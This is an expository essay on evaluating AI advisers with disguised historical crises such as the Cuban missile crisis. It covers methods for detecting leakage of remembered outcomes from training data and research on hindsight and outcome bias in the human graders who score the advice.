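Political scientists disguised a past crisis for human players long before language models existed. Hermann and Hermann (1967), in *An Attempt to Simulate the Outbreak of World War I*, describe two games they ran at Northwestern University in the summer of 1961. Students played the leaders of five disguised countries that stood for the powers of July 1914. They received a history of the international situation, statements of each government's policies, personality sketches of the leaders, and real diplomatic messages with identifying details masked.

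The messages contained no explicit information about geography, because the game the Hermanns adapted, the Inter-Nation Simulation, has no map. This removed a large clue to which crisis it was, but also Germany's position between France and Russia, which had shaped its plans for a war on two fronts.

A questionnaire listed several historical situations and asked how closely the game resembled each. Most players ticked more than one, so their answers don't reliably show how many had recognised 1914. Hermann and Hermann admit they could not tell how much more the game resembled 1914 than, say, Hitler's ultimatum to Poland. They also didn't ask when players had noticed the resemblance, and a messenger seems to have suggested the First World War to several players near the end of one run. Hermann and Hermann later thought that an open question instead of a list might have produced fewer mentions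 of that war.

The messengers filled in the same questionnaire, and six of the nine reported a similarity to the First World War. The Hermanns suggest that messengers noticed the similarity more easily because their job gave them an overall view of events. An AI adviser that reads a complete case file also gets an overall view, so a disguise that works on players may fail on the adviser.

The Hermanns had doubts about publishing. They warned that two runs could only illustrate what a larger programme might do, and said they were trying out a way to evaluate simulations, not showing that this one was accurate.

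### The same war with language models

Bremer (1970), in *National and International Systems*, replaced the human players of the Inter-Nation Simulation with a computer model. Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *War and Peace (WarAgent)*, had language models play the countries in the First World War, the Second World War and China's Warring States period. They changed the countries' names and slightly altered the historical facts so that the models would not simply repeat what they had read.

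The best model, GPT-4, scored 78 percent for matching the real alliances of 1914, 55 percent for declarations of war and 92 percent for mobilisations, averaged over seven runs. To see what answers from memory would look like, Hua and colleagues restored the real names and told the models to replicate history. All three models they tested then scored 97 percent on alliances but below 20 percent on declarations of war, because they listed declarations from the whole war instead of only its first weeks. The disguised runs varied much more and included non-intervention treaties that nobody signed in 1914.

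These differences suggest that the disguised models weren't reciting the record, but they don't isolate the disguise's effect. The named runs also included an instruction to replicate history, and Hua and colleagues scored them after two rounds instead of six. A clean comparison would change only the names. The disguise may also have been easy to see through. The profile of Britain describes a small island with a large colonial empire and a navy bigger than the next two combined. Unless the small changes altered those facts, a model could probably recognize the country without its name.

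Hua and colleagues also retrained GPT-3.5 on 108 examples in which the war of 1914 never happened. The retrained model still produced a world war, which they took as a sign that the result didn't come from memory. But 108 examples are unlikely to outweigh all the material about 1914 in the model's original training data.

### How SocietyBench hides an event

*SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) automated the disguise and added a check for whether the model recognises the event. It used five events: a harassment dispute at a university library in Wuhan, a conflict between the United States and Iran, the American ruling on TikTok, the threat to remove the computer company Super Micro from NASDAQ, and President Trump's tariffs. The method has five steps.

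1. A program collects news and social media posts about the event and arranges them in a dated timeline.
2. It replaces every name using a table made for that event, and moves every date by the same number of days, chosen at random up to 180 in either direction.
3. Three language models act as auditors. Each reads the disguised text and tries to say what the event was and when it happened.
4. If an auditor names the event, the program rejects it. If the best guess is only the right type of event, the program replaces more details or chooses a new date shift, and the auditors try again, up to five times.
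5. A final pass compares the text with the original and repairs anything that the replacements have garbled.

The models being tested then read the timeline up to a cutoff and forecast what comes next. Half the overall score is for probabilities and half for dates. Answering 50 percent to every probability question scores 50, and so does guessing the middle of each permitted date range. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models, at 75.0, and the lowest two scored 63.4.

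The probability score uses the distance between forecast and outcome instead of its square, so it rewards overconfidence. If an event has a 70 percent chance, a forecaster who says 70 percent has an expected error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while one who says 100 percent has an expected error of 0.30. Wang and colleagues rescored the answers with the Brier score, which uses the square, and the models ranked in the same order.

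The date shift blocks only the simplest kind of recall, which is giving the real dates from memory. A model that did this would score very badly, and the tested models did much better. But the shift leaves the intervals between events unchanged, so a model that recognises the missile crisis can still use what it remembers of the thirteen-day timeline.

The audit also lets some events through too easily. After the fifth attempt, the program accepts an event even if the auditors can still identify its type. The audit also uses only three auditors. If each has a 30 percent chance of recognising a crisis, and their guesses are independent, there is about a 34 percent chance (0.7³) that all three will miss it. Models trained on similar text probably miss the same clues, which would raise that chance.

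### What a one-point difference means

When Wang and colleagues restored the real names and dates, the probability score rose by only 1.0 point on average. They conclude that the models' judgements didn't depend on remembering who was involved. The small gain suggests at least that the disguise did little to hurt the models' performance, because real names would also have restored any legitimate background knowledge the models needed.

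But the result doesn't show that the disguise blocked a strong memory. If the disguise had done so, removing it should have raised the score a lot. Either the models had little useful memory of these events, or they had already recognised them in disguise, in which case the real names added nothing.

It seems more likely that the models remembered little about the events. They averaged 76.1 on questions about things that didn't happen and only 60.3 on things that did, but a model that remembered the events should have found the real ones easier to confirm. The events are also fairly recent, so some of the outcomes may have come after a model's training cutoff. The one-point effect for TikTok is therefore almost no evidence of how much a disguise would change a score on a crisis as famous as the Cuban missile crisis.

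### When the disguise does the damage

A much smaller test seems to show the opposite. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a fairly small open model from OpenAI five scientific episodes, each with two rival explanations, such as dark energy and grey dust. The model had to pick the explanation that changed how physicists described the world. It was right 87 percent of the time with the real names and 48 percent of the time with every name replaced. Guessing would score 50 percent.

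That looks like recall, and the paper says the model behaved as though it were recalling. But results worsened most on the two of the five episodes that were invented, where the model had no history to remember.

| Episodes | Right with names | Right without names |
|---|---|---|
| Three from history | 32 of 36 | 23 of 36 |
| Two invented | 20 of 24 | 6 of 24 |

Of the 23 correct answers that the model lost, 14 were on the invented episodes, so renaming evidently made the task harder for reasons other than memory. The model still scored 100 percent on relativity without names because it could recognise the formula. The test is too small to give a reliable estimate, but it shows why a tester should disguise some invented crises along with the real ones. If scores fall just as much on the invented crises, the fall on the real ones is not evidence that the model was relying on memory.

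Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) measured this damage on ordinary tasks in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*. They tested five older models on eleven benchmarks, and hiding names usually lowered the scores. An adviser with a case file has to find and combine information from several documents and also reason through several steps. GPT-4o mini fell from 0.80 to 0.32 on a task that required the first skill, but stayed at 0.70 on long puzzles that required the second.

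Some of the failures came from careless replacement. In one question the program replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with labels, and the model could no longer identify the cause of a solar eclipse. In another it hid the exchange rates, and the model answered that the euro had fallen when it had risen. A tester disguising the crisis of October 1962 should therefore keep figures that matter to the decision, such as the estimate that an air strike would destroy 90 to 95 percent of the missiles.

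The choice of replacement for names also affects scores. On the reasoning puzzles, GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 when each name had its own consistent label, 0.58 when general categories such as "city" replaced the names, and 0.52 when the names were blacked out. Warning the model that the text had been anonymised made no clear difference. Deußer and colleagues also found that the more capable models lost the most, which makes this a less promising way to test a leading adviser.

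### Cuba in three disguises

The lightest disguise for the Cuban missile crisis changes only the names and dates. The United States becomes Norland, the Soviet Union becomes Estmark and Cuba becomes Merrow. The adviser reads that Norland has photographed Estmark's nuclear missiles on Merrow, an island ninety miles from Norland's coast. This keeps nearly all the strategic content, provided the file describes each leader's past behaviour, which the adviser can no longer recall from a name like "Khrushchev". But any current model would almost certainly recognise the crisis, because no other crisis in history looks like it.

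Even small details would give away the identity of a disguised crisis. Moving 22 October to 22 March, for example, also moves the American congressional elections from 6 November to early April, which is the wrong time of year for them. A realistic file makes the crisis harder to disguise, because every unrelated item in the president's intelligence summary helps to date it, and removing those items relies on hindsight.

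A deeper disguise changes the geography and the weapon. Merrow is now a mountain republic on Norland's border, where Estmark is secretly installing rockets armed with nerve gas. Every part arrives on a single railway. Norland can negotiate in private, close the railway, bomb the sites or invade. A good model might still recognise the combination of a secret deployment, a choice between cutting off supplies and striking, and similar Norland weapons near Estmark that Norland could offer to withdraw in exchange. Leaving those weapons out of the scenario would hide the crisis better, but it would also rule out the trade that helped to end the real one.

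This version also loses important content. Nerve gas doesn't threaten both countries with destruction in an afternoon, so the adviser has less reason to fear escalation. A ship that takes days to arrive gives its government time to order it back, while a train may reach the border overnight. The tester can make the train journey longer, but must first notice that the delay mattered.

The most thorough disguise keeps only the options, the payoffs and what each side knows. In the Cuban missile crisis, one side discovers that a rival will finish a threatening project in about two weeks, and the rival doesn't yet know of the discovery. The first side can talk, cut off supplies, destroy most of the project or seize all of it. The tester can build a structurally equivalent case by putting these elements into a new story, such as a dispute over a dam. A model could still connect the story with Cuba,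 because textbooks often use the missile crisis to explain the game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both do worst if neither does.

The payoffs are the hardest part to write. If the tester states that the rival would rather withdraw than fight, the adviser can safely recommend cutting off supplies. Kennedy did not know that about Khrushchev, and much of his problem was finding out. The tester should instead describe the evidence Kennedy's staff had about Khrushchev's intentions, adapted to fit the new story. Each piece of evidence makes the case more realistic but also makes the original crisis easier to recognise.

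The middle version is probably the most useful for the Cuban missile crisis, but a tester can run all three. If the adviser recommends a blockade when only the names have changed but an air strike when only the structure is left, it may have chosen the blockade because it remembered what happened. The missing detail could also explain the difference, so the tester needs people to judge whether the versions still pose the same problem.

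### Checking the disguise with people and models

Experts can first list what drove the original decision, including the options, the deadlines, what each side knew and how each might respond. Other experts, who don't know which crisis the disguised file is based on, then make the same list from that file. If the second group sees no way to approach the rival privately, but the first considers this a serious option, the rewriting has changed the problem. Comparing lists is safer than comparing recommendations, because anyone who reads the original Cuban file already knows that the blockade ended peacefully.

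Experts can also estimate how likely the rival is to retaliate against each option. For this comparison the tester should use a crisis that neither group recognises. Suppose that the tester will accept a difference of 10 percentage points between the two groups' averages, and that individual estimates within each group have a standard deviation of 20. With *n* experts in each group, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference is about

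1.96 × 20 × √(2/*n*).

With ten experts in each group, the margin is nearly 18 points. Reducing it to 10 takes 31 in each group, and even then the averages have to match exactly. No tester could do that for 80 crises, so it makes sense to check a few this way and rely on the lists for the rest.

The tester should ask every reader of a disguised case whether it reminds them of anything and, if so, at what point they noticed. The Hermanns recommended asking this as an open question. The adviser should also take part in this recognition audit, in a separate session, because weaker auditors can miss a resemblance that it would notice. The audit can show that a disguise has failed, but it can't prove that one has worked.

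Testers also have to distinguish recognition from analogy. An adviser should notice a resemblance to Cuba in a real crisis in 2027, but the same remark reveals the answer in a test set in 1962.

### Changing the right answer

In a reversed variant, the tester keeps the setting but changes a few facts so that the historical choice would be wrong. An adviser that remembers "blockade" as the answer will then wrongly recommend a blockade.

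In the original version of the mountain republic scenario, some rocket parts are still on the way, Estmark's soldiers guard the sites, and a strike would miss a few rockets. In the reversed version, all the parts have arrived, no Estmark soldiers are present, and a strike would destroy all the rockets. Suppose that a war counts as 100 points of harm, leaving the rockets in place without a war counts as 10, and removing them peacefully counts as zero. The numbers in this example are made up.

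| Version and option | Chance of war | Chance that the rockets stay without a war | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, close the railway | 10% | 30% | 13 |
| Original, air strike | 25% | 10% | 26 |
| Reversed, close the railway | 10% | 80% | 18 |
| Reversed, air strike | 5% | 0% | 5 |

Of these two options, closing the railway is better in the original version and an air strike is better in the reversed one. If the file includes the probabilities, the adviser only has to do arithmetic. If it includes only the facts, experts have to agree beforehand that the facts change which option is better.

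Testers should score the two versions as a pair and give credit only if both answers are right. An adviser that always recommends closing the railway then scores zero, and one that picks at random among four options gets both right one time in sixteen. A third version should change something that doesn't matter, such as the size of Norland's harvest, to catch an adviser that changes its answer whenever the text changes. Some reversals should make negotiation the right choice in a crisis where the real government used force. Otherwise an adviser that is generally reluctant to recommend bombing would seem to be repeating history.

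Hua and colleagues changed the facts of 1914 in a similar way, though they were studying the causes of war and had no right answers to score against. When they replaced the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand with a sunny day on which nothing happened, the countries played by GPT-4 mobilised but did not go to war in any of three runs. A naval incident between Britain and Germany led to war in one run out of three, and a clash between Austria-Hungary and Russia in two out of three, so the models were responding to the trigger.

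Cutting the German army to a third of its size and tripling the French one made no clear difference. Germany still entered the war in about the fourth round on average, and France was no more willing to declare war. The models may have been reproducing the familiar history of 1914, or they may have given little weight to the size of armies.

### Worlds that can run again

Even when experts agree, they can only give an opinion about what would have happened, but a tester using a wholly simulated world can find out. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, supported this kind of work in its FOCUS programme on counterfactual forecasting.

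In a test of advice, the tester saves the simulated world just before a government decides, asks the adviser what to do, and then runs the world forward many times under each option. If closing the railway leads to war in 200 runs out of 1,000, the chance of war from closing it in that world is about 20 percent, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The tester can score a recommendation by its regret, which is the average result of the best option minus that of the option the adviser chose. The tester can therefore see the results of every option, whereas no one can know what would have followed the air strike that Kennedy didn't order. The adviser also has no ending to remember, as long as the tester creates a new world for each test and keeps the results private.

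But the answers are correct only for the simulated world. In the WarAgent simulation, agents declared war in the first round when Hua and colleagues wrote general instructions that encouraged aggression, but none declared war in ten rounds when the instructions advised caution. A tester who used that simulation to grade advice about a blockade could make the advice look safe or reckless by editing a few sentences of the instructions.

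## Measuring the leakage that remains

Testers can't rely on instructions or disguises to keep an adviser's memory of how a real crisis ended out of its answers. They can still try to estimate how much that memory improved its score, then correct for it.

### Why comparing before and after fails

The obvious way to estimate the remaining leakage is to take the difference between an adviser's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, made a similar comparison where memory could not have played any part. They gave each of five leading models questions from public forecasting sites, using only those whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after that model's documented cutoff. They then split each model's questions at the middle date and compared its scores on the older and newer halves.

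Four of the five models did significantly better on the older half of the questions. Their lead over the human forecasters on the sites, measured by Brier score, was 0.044 to 0.061 larger on those questions than on the newer ones. The models could not have had access to the outcomes, so an auditor who took such a gap as a sign of leakage would have been wrong about all four.

The gap came from how soon after the training cutoff the questions fell. A model whose training text ends in December 2025 has more recent information for questions about January 2026 than for questions about July, so it can do better on the January questions without having seen the answers. The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff and therefore the shortest span of questions. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to the same few months of 2026, every gap shrank to 0.017 or less, with GPT-5.5's falling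 from 0.061 to 0.008.

### What scores alone can show

Let *m* be the average Brier score that an adviser gets on questions from before its cutoff, and *m*₀ the average it would have got without having read the outcomes. The inflation is

*B* = *m*₀ − *m*.

A backtest gives the tester *m* but never *m*₀. If memory can only help, *m*₀ is at least as high as *m*, and no Brier score can exceed 1. Zhang and Stadie prove that the scores narrow the answer no further than this:

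0 ≤ *B* ≤ 1 − *m*.

If an adviser averages 0.12, the inflation could be anything from zero to 0.88. Asking more questions makes *m* more precise but doesn't narrow the range.

The top of the range is unrealistic, since it would require an adviser that is always certain and always wrong. A tester could reasonably assume that an honest adviser would do no worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50 percent. That lowers the maximum to 0.13, but a very good forecaster and one with no skill that remembers many of the outcomes could still have the same record. To tell them apart, the tester needs information from outside the backtest.

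### How much a partial memory is worth

Zhang and Stadie model partial memory as a blend of the honest forecast *h* and the outcome *y* (1 or 0, as in the Brier score). If *w* is the weight of the memory, the adviser's forecast is

*p* = (1 − *w*)*h* + *wy*.

Subtracting *y* from both sides gives *p* − *y* = (1 − *w*)(*h* − *y*). Squaring this gives a Brier score of (1 − *w*)²*b*, where *b* = (*h* − *y*)² is the honest score. The memory therefore saves

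*b* − (1 − *w*)²*b* = *b* × *w*(2 − *w*).

Suppose an adviser would honestly have given 30 percent to an event that happened.

| Weight of memory | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.49 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 0.2401 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.1225 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

A perfect memory given half its full weight still produces three quarters of the gain, so an instruction that halved that weight would remove only a quarter of the inflation.

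How much memory improves the score also depends on how surprising the outcome was. If the honest forecast already gave the outcome a 95 percent probability, its score is 0.0025, and memory can hardly improve it. Memory improves the score most when the outcome would have surprised an honest forecaster and the training text covered it well. Many famous crises meet both conditions.

### Two estimators

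One way to estimate leakage is to check whether an adviser's Brier score jumps for the worse at a known training cutoff, a method statisticians call regression discontinuity. The adviser's ability to forecast without remembering outcomes should change gradually from one week's events to the next, but its memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff. The size of the jump therefore estimates the leakage just before the cutoff.

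The jump can be too small for two reasons. Some outcomes are practically settled before they are official, so a model can correctly predict events just after its cutoff without having seen the results. The developer may also have collected the text when little had been written about the last events before the cutoff. So even when the jump is small, there can be much more leakage on older events.

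The other estimator, difference-in-differences, compares the adviser with a control model whose training text ended before any of the questions were settled. In this invented example, "before" and "after" mean before and after the adviser's training cutoff.

| Model | Brier score before | Brier score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Clean control | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.03 |

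The control has no memorized outcomes, so its change of 0.03 reflects recency and question difficulty. The remaining 0.05 of the adviser's change is the estimated inflation, so the adjusted score is 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17.

The adviser's 0.12 cancels out of this calculation:

0.12 + (0.20 − 0.12) − 0.03 = 0.20 − 0.03 = 0.17.

The adjusted score is the adviser's score on questions it could not have read about, corrected for how much harder they were for the control. The adviser's answers about the past are needed to estimate the inflation but do not affect the adjusted score.

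Li and colleagues compare DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 in the same way. DeepSeek's score was 0.094 worse on the later questions than on the late-2024 ones, and GPT-5.1's was 0.006 worse. If both scores would have worsened by the same amount without leakage, then leakage improved DeepSeek's score on the late-2024 questions by about 0.09.

The control doesn't have to be as good as the adviser, but its honest performance has to change by the same amount between earlier and later questions. A very weak control might score 0.25 on both. In the invented example, that would raise the estimated inflation from 0.05 to 0.08, because all of the adviser's honest advantage on earlier questions would count as memory. Zhang and Stadie saw this when they estimated the inflation of a Qwen model. The estimate was 0.020 with GPT-5 as the control and 0.055 with the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo, though neither differed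 significantly from zero.

### A test with planted answers

To check the estimators, Zhang and Stadie planted the leakage themselves. They further trained two copies of an open Qwen model on about 95 million tokens of text, mixed with made-up news reports about 988 forecasting questions. Only one copy's reports included the outcomes. Each report appeared a random number of times, from 0 to 64.

The copy trained on the outcomes gained nothing on questions with no reports, about 0.01 on those with one, and 0.063 on those with 64. Among the questions with 64 reports, it gained 0.010 on the easiest fifth and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The partial-memory formula predicted this pattern but overestimated the gain on the hardest questions.

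A jump also appeared at the correct cutoff date, of 0.052 for the copy that had read the outcomes and 0.012 for the other. There was no significant jump at a false cutoff 120 days earlier. But the true gain on the planted questions averaged only 0.024, less than half the measured jump of 0.052.

Part of the excess arose because 83 percent of the planted outcomes were "no". The model learned to lean towards "no" on every question, which hurt its score after the cutoff, where "yes" was correct more often. Using the other copy as the control doesn't solve this, because the two copies' before-and-after gaps were 0.053 and 0.001, which still gives an estimate of 0.052. Real training text probably causes less of a lean than hundreds of planted reports do, but the experiment is better evidence that these methods can detect leakage than that they can measure it.

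On four leading models, the jump method found no significant leakage at their own cutoffs, but it could reliably detect only jumps of at least 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model. A more sensitive comparison, using forecasts that related models had made before the outcomes were known, found a jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff. This is fairly good evidence of some leakage, but only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff, and the method also produced jumps of up to 0.048 at dates with no cutoff.

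### When does the training text really end?

To use either estimator, we need to know which outcomes the adviser could have read about. Paleka and colleagues note that developers publish cutoffs to warn users that a model's answers may be out of date, not to guarantee that the model contains no later information. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 said there was no public record of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They can't confirm that this was leakage, because by October newspapers were already discussing a visit and the model may have guessed. But its first answer shows that a model's denial is poor evidence of what is in its weights.

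A stated cutoff may also cover only the main training text, not the human ratings collected later. The provider's hidden instructions to a chatbot can add newer facts. Claude's instructions reportedly included Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024.

Some models' reliable knowledge ends before their declared cutoff. OpenAI declared a cutoff of July 2024 for GPT-OSS-120B, but *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that its reliable knowledge ended in September 2023. The model's own responses gave a cutoff of September 2021. *Dated Data* (2024) found that a single model's effective cutoff can differ between sources, partly because web collections contain text older than their dates suggest.

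Paleka and colleagues recommend using events from after a model's release to be sure that the outcomes are new to it, since developers rarely change the weights after that. This gives the control method a safe "after" period, but it doesn't help the jump method, which needs the date when the model's memory stops. If a tester puts the cutoff in the wrong month, one side of it will mix remembered and unremembered outcomes, and the jump will shrink.

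### The same figures in 2030

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) developed a check that needs neither an exact cutoff nor a control model. They gave a model a few American economic statistics and asked for a forecast one year ahead. Then they repeated the request with the same statistics but gave the current date as February 2030. Both prompts told the model not to use any other knowledge from later than three years before the real date. If the model followed this instruction, the two sets of forecasts should match.

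One study tested Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version of the date. All three models failed on interest rates, inflation and growth. The differences were especially noticeable around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic.

The prompt for 15 November 2008 gave growth of 0.8 percent, inflation of 3.7 percent and a Federal Reserve interest rate of 1 percent. With the real date, most of the answers that Eliseev and Seleznev read treated these figures as the start of a recession. The models emphasized the risk of rising inflation more when the date was changed to 2030, and their forecasts for all three figures were higher.

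The models might simply respond differently to different years. To check this, the researchers gave them the same statistics with various future dates up to 2035. In some cases the forecasts changed with the future date, but usually by much less than they changed between the real date and 2030.

A model can fail this test without using the outcome. Lehman Brothers had failed by 15 November 2008, so a model could forecast a recession from what people knew at the time. That would break the instruction to ignore everything after November 2005, but it wouldn't require any knowledge of 2009. A second version of the test moved the limit to the forecast date, and the models failed again. In that version they were allowed to use information from the autumn of 2008, so the difference may reflect both legitimate background and hindsight.

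Some answers did contain clear hindsight. In a test set on 15 August 2008, Qwen3 based an inflation forecast partly on the sharp fall in oil prices in "late 2008 and early 2009". *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), an earlier paper by Zhang and Stadie, looks for this kind of leak by splitting a model's reasons into separate claims and dating each one. The method would probably miss the leak in many of DeepSeek's answers for November 2008, because they mentioned nothing from after the limit and looked suspicious only in the comparison with 2030.

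### Back to October 1962 and September 2008

A jump at a December 2025 cutoff measures how well an adviser remembers the autumn of 2025, not October 1962. Zhang and Stadie tried to extend their estimates further back with dated programming problems from 2023 to 2025. Their correction to one version of GPT-4o's success rate ranged from −10.5 to +17.2 percentage points, depending on the curve they fitted. Even the direction of the correction was in doubt over two years, so nobody should use this method to extrapolate over the sixty-three years back to 1962.

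A tester could instead use only crises close to the cutoff, but there are too few. The International Crisis Behavior Project's list averages about five crises a year, so only two or three would fall within 90 days of a cutoff.

A clean control for 1962 would need training text that ended before the crisis, which would make it far weaker than the adviser. It would also have to forecast events from after the adviser's cutoff, in a world it had never read about. Suppose it scores 0.25 on both the Cuban questions and those from 2026, while the adviser scores 0.01 on Cuba and 0.20 on 2026. The estimated inflation is then 0.19 and the adjusted score is 0.20, which is the same as the adviser's score for 2026, so the Cuban questions have added no information. ChronoGPT's early versions would also be too weak a control for September 2008.

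The partial-memory formula doesn't help when the memory is nearly complete. Suppose an adviser assigns a 99 percent probability to the Soviet withdrawal. If the weight of its memory is 0.98, its honest forecast was 50 percent, but if the weight is 0.99, its honest forecast was zero. No existing method can measure the weight that precisely. Zhang and Stadie also describe a check that rewords each question several times and looks for a statistical link between the forecasts and their remaining errors. It can detect partial memory but not perfect memory, which leaves no errors.

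A tester could give an adviser the economic figures that the Fed had on the morning of 16 September 2008, once with the real date and once with a date in 2030. For the Cuban missile crisis, changing the date would not be enough, because the Soviet Union no longer exists. The tester would also have to disguise the countries, which could itself change the advice.

Even a clear failure would show only that the adviser's answers depend on recognising the period, not how much to correct the score. A tester reporting a score for October 1962 should therefore give the raw figure and say that they don't know how much leakage has inflated it.

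## Grading the advice without grading the outcome

Even if a tester could remove all knowledge of how the Cuban missile crisis ended from an AI adviser, the graders would still know. This matters most for recommendations, because testers have to judge these by their reasoning, and the same reasoning can look better to graders who know that the crisis ended well. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1970s, using past wars, riots and medical operations.

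### One war with four endings

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff gave students 150-word accounts of events they were unlikely to know. One account covered Britain's war with the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, another covered a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two were psychotherapy cases. Each student estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one outcome as true, a different outcome for each group, so three of these groups read a false ending. The table gives the average estimates for the war.

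| Outcome | Students who read no ending | Students who read this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true ending) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

In all 24 comparisons across the accounts, reading that an outcome had happened raised the average probability readers assigned to it, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Fischhoff called this tendency to see a known outcome as having been likely all along "creeping determinism."

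Some of this shift could be reasonable, since a British victory is evidence that the British were strong. Fischhoff therefore asked other students to answer as if they didn't know the ending. The correct answers were those given by students who hadn't been told an ending, and the estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. Students asked to guess the answers of others who didn't know the ending were 8.7 points too high. A grader who thinks Kennedy's staff should have seen something coming is making the same kind of guess.

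The endings also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who read that the British won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 for those who read that the Gurkhas won and 4.28 for those who read no ending. This is a serious problem for grading, because much of a grader's work is deciding which facts a memo should have used.

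### The same operation, success or death

Outcome bias can appear even when the grader knows the exact odds the decision-maker faced. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

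Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but they had given higher ratings to the decisions that turned out well.

In a later experiment, students read about a man who took $200 for certain instead of an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his choice 15.1 when told the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 when told it would have paid $300, though he received $200 either way. Beliefs about the option not taken can therefore also change a grade, and most people who judge the blockade of Cuba have a belief about what an air strike would have led to.

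*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online. Each person read only one version, whereas the students in the original study had read both, and many remembered their earlier answer.

| Who chose the operation | Average after success | Average after death | Difference in standard deviations | Same difference in 1988 |
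|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.53 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.21 |

The effect was much larger than in the original study, though the two are hard to compare because the design changed. No group rated the decision without being told the outcome, so we can't tell whether success raised the ratings or death lowered them.

Only 44 participants said that outcomes should not count, and even they gave higher ratings after success than after failure (1.71 against 0.96). A tester therefore can't assume that graders think the outcome is irrelevant, or that those who do will ignore it.

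### What reduces the two biases

The evidence for creeping determinism is more mixed. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. A 2021 attempt with 890 people found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, but the database records the other two, from 2024 and 2025, as failures.

Broader reviews suggest a real but modest effect. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 and called the effect small, with a correlation of 0.17. If the groups with and without outcome knowledge are equal in size, that correlation corresponds to

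2 × 0.17 / √(1 − 0.17²) ≈ 0.35 standard deviations,

so the two reviews nearly agree.

Warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. *I knew it all along* recounts a 1977 experiment in which Fischhoff described the bias to people and told them to avoid it, but they showed it anyway. LessWrong's *Hindsight bias* describes an experiment in which people judged whether a failure to guard against a flood was negligent. Of those who knew the flood had happened, 57 percent said it was, compared with 56 percent of a group who were also told to avoid hindsight.

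Thinking about other endings works better. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, found that considering any plausible alternative outcome reduced bias, even if it wasn't the opposite of what happened. But asking for too many alternatives can increase bias. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people listed either four or twelve ways that a football game or the 2000 American presidential election could have turned out differently. Those who listed twelve found it hard, apparently concluded that few other endings had been possible, and showed more bias. A tester could ask each grader to list two or three other ways the crisis might have ended.

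Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 finding by Sezer and colleagues that drawing raters' attention to the decision-maker's intentions before they give a rating reduces outcome bias. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, report that outcome bias and hindsight bias affect the evaluation of decisions independently. A remedy for one may therefore leave the other in place, but withholding the outcome from the grader deals with both.

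### Luck in October 1962

People praise the blockade of Cuba largely because no war followed. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had urged an air strike, wrote in *Esquire* in 1969 that Kennedy had succeeded through "plain dumb luck". Acheson had an interest in saying so, since Kennedy had rejected his advice. But Kennedy himself later put the odds of the Soviet Union going to war at between one in three and even, according to his speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen.

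Kennedy gave that figure after the crisis, so it may be distorted too. Fischhoff describes a study in which people predicted what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later tried to recall their predictions. When they believed an event hadn't happened, they remembered giving it a lower probability than they had. A similar error would have made Kennedy's remembered odds of war too low. But a president describing a success also has a reason to make it sound dangerous.

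We can work out how much the peaceful ending should change a grader's mind. Suppose a grader thinks it equally likely that the blockade carried a 5 percent risk of war or a 40 percent risk. Peace had a 95 percent chance in the first case and a 60 percent chance in the second. Once the grader learns that there was no war, the probability that the blockade was the safer kind is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 61 percent.

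The outcome therefore justifies raising confidence that the blockade was wise from 50 percent to 61 percent, which is far from proof. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns that people who underestimate how surprising the past was may often be surprised by what happens next.

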